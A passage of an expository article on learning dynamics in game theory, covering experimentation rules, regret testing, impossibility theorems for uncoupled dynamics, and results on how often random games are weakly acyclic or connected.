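The players can move from (M,C) to (T,L) after only one experiment. Suppose both are content at (M,C). The column player tries R, gets 2 instead of 1 and adopts it. The row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and stays there, so the row player becomes watchful and then discontent. If the row player now happens to pick T twice, the column player gets 0 twice and becomes discontent too. Both then pick at random, and they may choose (T,L) and accept it.

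A single experiment cannot move the players away from the equilibrium. If the row player tries M at (T,L), that player gets 0 and goes back to T. The column player also gets 0 and becomes watchful, but the payoff returns to 1 in the next period. Leaving the equilibrium takes at least two experiments, so as ε goes to 0 the players spend nearly all their time there, whereas under simple experimentation they spent nearly all of it on the cycle.

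Under Young's learning rule, players who observe only their own actions and payoffs can be at a pure equilibrium nearly all the time in almost every game that has one. Pradelski and Young published a variant in 2012 under which, in almost all such games, players spend most of their time at a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

### When reaching equilibrium makes players worse off

In that example, the players do worse by reaching the equilibrium. Each gets 1 at (T,L), but averages 1.5 on the cycle by alternating between 1 and 2. Players who accept only better replies would never have left the cycle. The wider guarantee does not by itself make anyone better off, but it is worth having if the aim is stable behaviour or if the equilibrium gives high payoffs, as it did when each player got 9.

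The search also requires moves that no player would make for immediate gain. To leave the cycle, someone must choose T or L, which pays 0 against the other player's current action, the least that player could get. If players never picked their currently worst action, they would stay on the cycle, even if the equilibrium paid 9. Hart and Mas-Colell make a similar point about Jordan's game, in which three players have two actions each. Avoiding the worst action there means always playing a best reply, which does not lead to the game's only equilibrium. They conclude that "exhaustive experimentation" is a key ingredient of rules that find equilibria in all games.

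An engineer can program drones to make moves that don't benefit them individually, but it is harder to explain why people would make such moves. This problem doesn't arise in weakly acyclic games, because players can reach an equilibrium through moves that each benefit the player who makes them.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, so the players have to learn probabilities instead of actions. Foster and Young proposed regret testing for this purpose in 2006. Each player keeps the same action probabilities for a long phase, apart from occasional experiments. If some action did better on average than the player's usual behaviour by more than a set tolerance, the player draws new probabilities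 at random for the next phase, and otherwise keeps the old ones.

With a tolerance of 0.05, two coin players who both draw new probabilities get close enough to one half about once in a hundred attempts. Halving the tolerance makes this about four times rarer. Foster and Young proved that in every finite two-player game, the rule can be set to keep behaviour close to equilibrium for any fraction of the time below 1. Germano and Lugosi extended the result in 2007 to almost all games with any number of players. They also showed that changing the rule's settings over time can make the players' probabilities converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. This is consistent with Babichenko's impossibility theorem, which concerns whether the actions themselves settle at a pure equilibrium.

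Hart and Mas-Colell extend the two-period rule for players who can see each other's actions. The players look for a repeated block of $K$ profiles instead of a single repeated profile. Each player checks whether their own action frequencies in the block are nearly a best reply to the other players' action frequencies. If this holds for every player, they repeat the block forever.

With $K=2$, the coin players may alternate between (heads, heads) and (tails, tails). Each shows heads half the time, as they would at the equilibrium, but the coins always match, so player 2 gets nothing. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore add random delays that break this pattern, so that the frequencies of whole profiles also converge to those of an approximate equilibrium.

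The search can take an extremely long time. The proof uses $K=400$ to ensure that no player can gain more than 0.02 in any two-player game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. The chance that 400 random profiles repeat the previous 400 is about $10^{-241}$.

Even then, the players follow a pattern rather than choosing each action with equilibrium probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no stationary uncoupled rule with finite recall can make the choice probabilities themselves converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. If the coin players tossed nearly fair coins forever, they would eventually get (heads, heads) in every period they can remember. Player 1 could not then tell this game from one in which player 2 always prefers heads and player 1 should choose heads with near certainty. Players can avoid this problem if they can choose what information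 to store, instead of remembering only the latest periods. They can then record suitable frequencies once they find them and use them as probabilities from then on.

Memory matters in much the same way without randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if players adjust their action probabilities continuously, by a fixed deterministic rule that depends only on everyone's current probabilities and the player's own payoff function, no such uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games, any deterministic rule that maps the current probabilities to the next ones fails from some starting point, even if the rule is not uncoupled. Their games are degenerate, so this is consistent with the result of Biggar and colleagues for nondegenerate games.

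In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) let each player keep extra variables, such as a forecast of how their payoffs will change. An earlier rule of this kind learns the equilibrium of the game that Hart and Mas-Colell used in 2003. Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action positive probability, some uncoupled rule with extra variables converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points, provided the game meets a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy.

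The rule may have to differ from game to game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables but different opponents. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring, while in the other, the players form two separate pairs. Under mild assumptions, no single rule can be stable at the fully mixed equilibria of both games. Stability requires a matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium to have a positive determinant, and changing who plays whom reverses the determinant's sign.

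Toonsi and Shamma show that players can learn some mixed equilibria only with extra variables that are unstable on their own. A player with such variables may fail to settle on a best reply even when the other players have stopped changing their behaviour.

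## How common weakly acyclic games are

Most of the convergence theorems for simple rules apply only to weakly acyclic games, so the theorems' usefulness depends partly on how common these games are. One way to measure this is to calculate the probability that a randomly drawn game is weakly acyclic.

### Drawing a game at random

In a random game with a fixed number of players and actions, each player's payoff at each profile is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each player is equally likely to have any strict ranking of the profiles. Better and best replies depend only on these rankings, so the choice of distribution makes no difference. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) explains that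 this amounts to drawing the best-reply graph at random. For each combination of the other players' actions, each of a player's own actions is equally likely to be the best reply.

With two players and two actions each, there are 16 equally likely best-reply graphs. Two are cycles with no pure equilibrium, twelve have one equilibrium, and two have two equilibria, as the driving game does. So 87.5% of these games have a pure equilibrium.

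The share is lower in large games. If $n$ players have $k$ actions each, all of them are playing best replies at a given profile with probability $1/k^n$. There are $k^n$ profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game. Rinott and Scarsini proved in 2000 that in large games this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

| Number of pure equilibria | Share of large random games |
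|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

The 37% comes from a limit. If each of $M$ profiles independently had a $1/M$ chance of being an equilibrium, the probability that none of them was one would be $(1-1/M)^M$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37, as $M$ grows. The profiles of a game are not quite independent, since two neighbouring profiles cannot both be equilibria when there are no ties, but this has little effect on the probability when there are many players or when at least two players have many actions. About 63% of these large random games therefore have a pure equilibrium.

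### Connected games

Johnston and colleagues study a property stronger than weak acyclicity. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-reply paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. The driving game is connected, because either driver can move first at a blocked profile. Suppose the road has three lanes and the drivers want to be in the same one. If they start in lanes 1 and 2, they can match in either of those lanes, but no better reply takes them to lane 3, so this game is weakly acyclic but not connected. A game with exactly one pure equilibrium is connected if and only if it is best-reply weakly acyclic.

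Their main theorem covers games with many players and relatively few actions. There are positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ such that, if no player has more than $\delta\sqrt{n/\log n}$ actions, then among generic games with a pure equilibrium

$$\text{share of connected games}\ \ge\ 1-e^{-cn}.$$

For any fixed number of actions, the share of exceptions therefore shrinks exponentially as players are added, but no faster. An earlier version of the paper (Johnston and colleagues, November 2023) shows that the share of games that are not best-reply weakly acyclic also shrinks no faster than exponentially.

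Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) had shown in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* that, when each player has two actions, best replies from any given profile can very probably reach the equilibria. A game is connected only if they can do so from every profile at once, and a game with 100 players and two actions each has about $10^{30}$ profiles.

In connected games, players can easily reach an equilibrium, but they can also easily move from one equilibrium to another. If a player makes a mistake at an equilibrium, best replies may then lead to any pure equilibrium in the game. For the same reason, a planner who decides who moves next can steer play from any non-equilibrium profile to whichever equilibrium the planner prefers. The three-lane example is not connected, because drivers who share lane 1 can end up in lane 2 after one of them strays there,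 but not in lane 3.

### Why the exceptions are rare

In a random game with 100 players and two actions each, every profile has 100 neighbours, one for each player who might switch. The best-reply arc between two neighbours is equally likely to point either way, so a typical profile has about 50 incoming arcs and 50 outgoing ones.

In the proof, a profile is good if these numbers are close to what one would expect, and nearly all profiles are good. A good profile can be reached from many profiles and can reach many others. Johnston and colleagues show that, with very high probability, paths lead from every good profile to every other good profile.

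The argument must also cover unusual profiles. A pure equilibrium has no outgoing arcs, but all 100 of its neighbours lead to it, and at least one of them is almost certain to be good or to have a good profile leading to it. A profile with only one dissatisfied player leads to a single neighbour, but that neighbour's other 99 arcs are still random, so the neighbour very probably leads to good profiles. A path therefore runs from the starting profile to a good one, through other good profiles, and then to the equilibrium.

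The traps that defeat simple uncoupled rules need several neighbouring profiles with only one dissatisfied player each. In a random game with $n$ players and two actions each, only $n$ of the $2^n$ profiles are like this on average. The smallest possible trap is a cycle of four such profiles, and the average number of these cycles in a game is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2^{3n-2}}.$$

With ten players this is about one in three million.

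Acyclic games, by contrast, are extremely rare. If all but two players keep their actions fixed, the other two play a two-player game, and Johnston and colleagues show that its best replies contain a cycle with probability at least 1/8. A game with ten players and two actions each contains 1,280 such two-player games that share no arcs, so the probability that none has a cycle is at most $(7/8)^{1280}$. Among games with a pure equilibrium, at most about 1 in $10^{74}$ is therefore acyclic. In general, the share with $n$ players is at most $e^{-cn2^n}$ for some positive constant $c$. Potential games are acyclic, so they are at least as rare.

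Johnston and colleagues also drew 10,000 games with a pure equilibrium for each of several combinations of players and actions. The connected share was close to 1 even in fairly small games. But small games can be a poor guide to large ones, as their results on super-connected games show. They call a game super-connected if every non-equilibrium profile can reach every profile that has at least one arc coming in. With three actions per player, the share of super-connected games was close to 0 at every size they simulated, yet they prove that it tends to 1 as players are added. They expect the rise to become visible from about 30 players. With four or more actions, the share tends to 0.

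### Two players with many actions

The theorem for many players does not cover games with few players and many actions, and with two players the result is the opposite. Suppose each of two players has $N$ actions and they take turns choosing best replies. Every time a player replies to an action that is new in the run, there are two ways for the search to end:

- The reply is the action the player is already using. Play has then reached an equilibrium, which happens with probability $1/N$.
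- The reply is an action the player used earlier and has since left. The other player will then respond as before, and play goes round a cycle forever.

The second outcome becomes more likely as the players use more actions. With 10,000 actions each, half of all runs end within about 170 moves. Each move has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the total chance is small. Heinrich and colleagues prove that for large $N$ it is about

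$$\sqrt{\pi/N},$$

or 1.8% for 10,000 actions. This counts all random games. Among those that have a pure equilibrium, the chance is about 2.8%.

Karelas and colleagues find that in large games with independent payoffs, the number of cycles in which each player uses $\ell$ actions approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $1/\ell$. A cycle with $\ell=1$ is a pure equilibrium, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. Adding the means for lengths up to order $\sqrt N$ gives an average total that grows like $\tfrac12\log N$. With $N=10{,}000$ actions per player, a game has about five cycles on average, one of which is an equilibrium.

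Best replies cannot leave a longer cycle once play has entered it. At each profile in the cycle, one player is already playing a best reply, and the other player's only best reply is the next move of the cycle. A two-player game without ties is therefore best-reply weakly acyclic only if it has a pure equilibrium and none of these longer cycles. Counting the graphs that meet this condition shows that such games make up about 8% of the games with a pure equilibrium when $N$ is 100, and less than 0.1% when $N$ is 10,000.

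Yet almost all of these games are weakly acyclic if players may choose any better reply. *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) proves that random better replies reach an equilibrium with probability $1-1/e$ plus an error of order $1/N$. Only about $1-1/e$ of the games have an equilibrium, so better replies almost always reach one when it exists.

The difference arises because a trap is harder to close off under better replies. In a trap of four profiles, formed by two rows and two columns, the best-reply condition is that the moving player's best action at each profile leads to the next profile on the cycle. Under better replies, there must also be no action outside the trap that improves on the moving player's current payoff, so the two actions inside must be that player's top two. When both players have 100 actions, a random game has on average 0.49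 four-profile traps under best replies, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ under better replies.

Large traps are unlikely for another reason. Suppose that a game has a pure equilibrium and that a better-reply trap contains 30 profiles in one row. If the row player moved from any of these to the equilibrium's row, the column player could move straight to the equilibrium. The row player must therefore prefer to stay put at all 30 profiles, which for a given pair of rows has probability $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion.

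In the 3×3 game of Marden and colleagues, best replies cycle forever, while a better reply that is not a best reply leads to the equilibrium. This is typical of large two-player games that have a pure equilibrium. So when two players have many actions, it matters a great deal whether a convergence theorem requires paths of better replies or of best replies.

### Three or more players with many actions

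Adding a third player usually makes it possible to leave a best-reply cycle. The other two players may cycle while the third keeps one action, but the third can break the cycle by switching at any profile where that action is not a best reply. A cycle of four profiles is therefore a trap only if the third player's action is a best reply at all four. With 100 actions, this has probability $1/100^4$, or one in a hundred million.

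In their 2026 paper on many-action games, Johnston and colleagues use these cycles to build routes to equilibrium. They fix the actions of everyone except players 1 and 2, which leaves a two-player game for each choice of the fixed actions. When the number of actions $k$ is large, each of these two-player games has at least a 1% chance of containing a long cycle that a substantial share of its profiles lead into. With high probability, players can get from any such cycle to any other, and from any non-equilibrium profile to one of them.

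A game with a pure equilibrium can still fail to be weakly acyclic, because hardly any profiles may lead to the equilibrium. We can estimate how often this happens by working backwards from an equilibrium of a three-player game. For each player, $k-1$ profiles lead directly to the equilibrium when that player moves, and these profiles form a line. Some of them are best replies for one of the other two players, so new lines of profiles lead to them, and so on. The number of new lines that each line adds approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2.

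This is a branching process, like a family tree in which each person has two children on average but some have none. The branch that starts from one line dies out with probability $x$, where $x$ is the smallest solution of

$$x=e^{2(x-1)},$$

or about 0.203. All three of the equilibrium's branches die out with probability $0.203^3$, or 0.84%. If any branch survives, it becomes so large that every non-equilibrium profile can very probably reach the equilibrium.

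For $n$ players, each line adds about $n-1$ new ones, and the equilibrium starts with $n$ branches, so extinction quickly becomes less likely. Among generic games with a pure equilibrium, the connected share tends to $1-\zeta_n$ as the number of actions grows:

| Players | Chance that few profiles lead to a given equilibrium | ζₙ, the share of games that are not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.84% | 1.32% |
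| Four | 0.001% | 0.002% |

The last column is larger because a game may have several equilibria, and in a connected game all of them must be easy to reach. For best-reply weak acyclicity, one such equilibrium is enough, because every non-equilibrium profile then has a path to it. The theorem behind these figures implies that only about 0.5% of the three-player games are not best-reply weakly acyclic.

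Johnston and colleagues combine this work with their theorem for many players to show that the connected share tends to 1 as players are added, regardless of how many actions they have. The combined theorem gives no rate of convergence, whereas the earlier one gives an exponential rate when there are few actions.

### The order of moves

Even when a path to an equilibrium exists, whether play reaches it can depend on the order in which players move. Heinrich and colleagues study players who make best replies one at a time, and compare choosing the next player at random with taking turns in a fixed order. With two players, the order makes no difference to the chance of reaching an equilibrium, but with more than two it makes a large difference. With 30 players and two actions each, their bound implies that play in a fixed order reaches an equilibrium in at most 3.5% of random games. Play in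 a random order reaches one in about 63%, which is nearly every game that has a pure equilibrium.

When players move in a fixed order, play that returns to an earlier profile at the same point in the round repeats forever. When the order is random, a different player may move the next time, so play need not repeat. Heinrich and colleagues also simulated three-player schedules that repeat a random sequence of moves. Longer sequences led to an equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took more steps on average.

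### What this changes about the impossibility theorem

Best-reply dynamics with inertia converge to a pure Nash equilibrium in every best-reply weakly acyclic game. When there are many players and few actions, they therefore converge in all but an exponentially small share of the generic games that have a pure equilibrium.

This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem that no rule of this simple kind works in every game with a pure equilibrium, because the theorem shows only that each such rule fails in at least one of these games, not how many. Johnston and colleagues write that their result "does not overturn this impossibility, but it limits its scope". The players still cannot tell whether their own game is one of the exceptions, because none of them knows the others' payoffs.

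The same calculation shows that the other rules for weakly acyclic games, including Young's adaptive play, rules based on regret and the payoff-based rules of Marden and colleagues, apply to more games, though it does not strengthen their guarantees. How common connected games are matters less for players who can use Hart and Mas-Colell's two-period rule, which does not require weak acyclicity.

### From random games to real ones

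These percentages weight all possible games equally, so they do not give the chance that a game from economics or engineering is weakly acyclic. Johnston and colleagues defend the equal weights by arguing that it is not obvious in advance which structures should count for more, but they also point out that congestion games, which are important in practice, are vanishingly rare among all possible games.

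Independent payoffs are especially unrealistic when there are many players. Suppose 1,000 drivers each choose between two roads. In a congestion game, one driver's switch changes the delays slightly and rarely affects anyone else's preference. In a random game, the same switch gives every other driver new, independent payoffs, so each has a 50% chance of preferring the road they are not on. Many of the paths in the proof exist because a single switch can change so many players' preferences.

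Structure can make equilibria easier or harder to find. Karelas and colleagues collect formulas for the average number of pure equilibria in several kinds of random two-player games. With ten actions each, they give the following values:

| Relation between the players' payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
| Identical | 5.3 |
| Symmetric (swapping the players' roles swaps their payoffs) | 1.9 |
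| Zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) | 0.0001 |

Even a little common interest can reverse the result for best replies. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, give two players the same payoff at each profile with probability $p$ and independent payoffs otherwise. As the number of actions grows, the probability that best replies reach an equilibrium tends to 0 if $p=0$, but to 1 if $p$ is any fixed positive number, even 1%. Simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues of three players who all move at once suggest a similar effect.

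The theorem for many players carries over to any class that contains at least a fixed share of the generic games with a pure equilibrium as players are added. Games with exactly three pure equilibria are one example, since they make up about 6% of all large random games. But most classes that matter in applications are too small for this argument. Johnston and colleagues suggest studying games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters, and games in which players affect only their neighbours. Games played in turns have payoff ties, so the random draw leaves them out too, but Kukushkin's theorem already covers them.

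For a particular application, a proof that uses the structure of the payoffs is therefore much better evidence than the share of random games that are weakly acyclic. That share is more informative when players' interests are complicated and nothing is known about how they fit together. Even then, 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium for any learning rule to reach.

A high connected share also does not mean that play will settle soon. Johnston and colleagues expect best replies with inertia to take exponentially long in random games. A random game with 100 players and two actions each has on average one pure equilibrium among about $10^{30}$ profiles. Because payoffs are independent, players have almost no indication of where an equilibrium is until play comes close to it.
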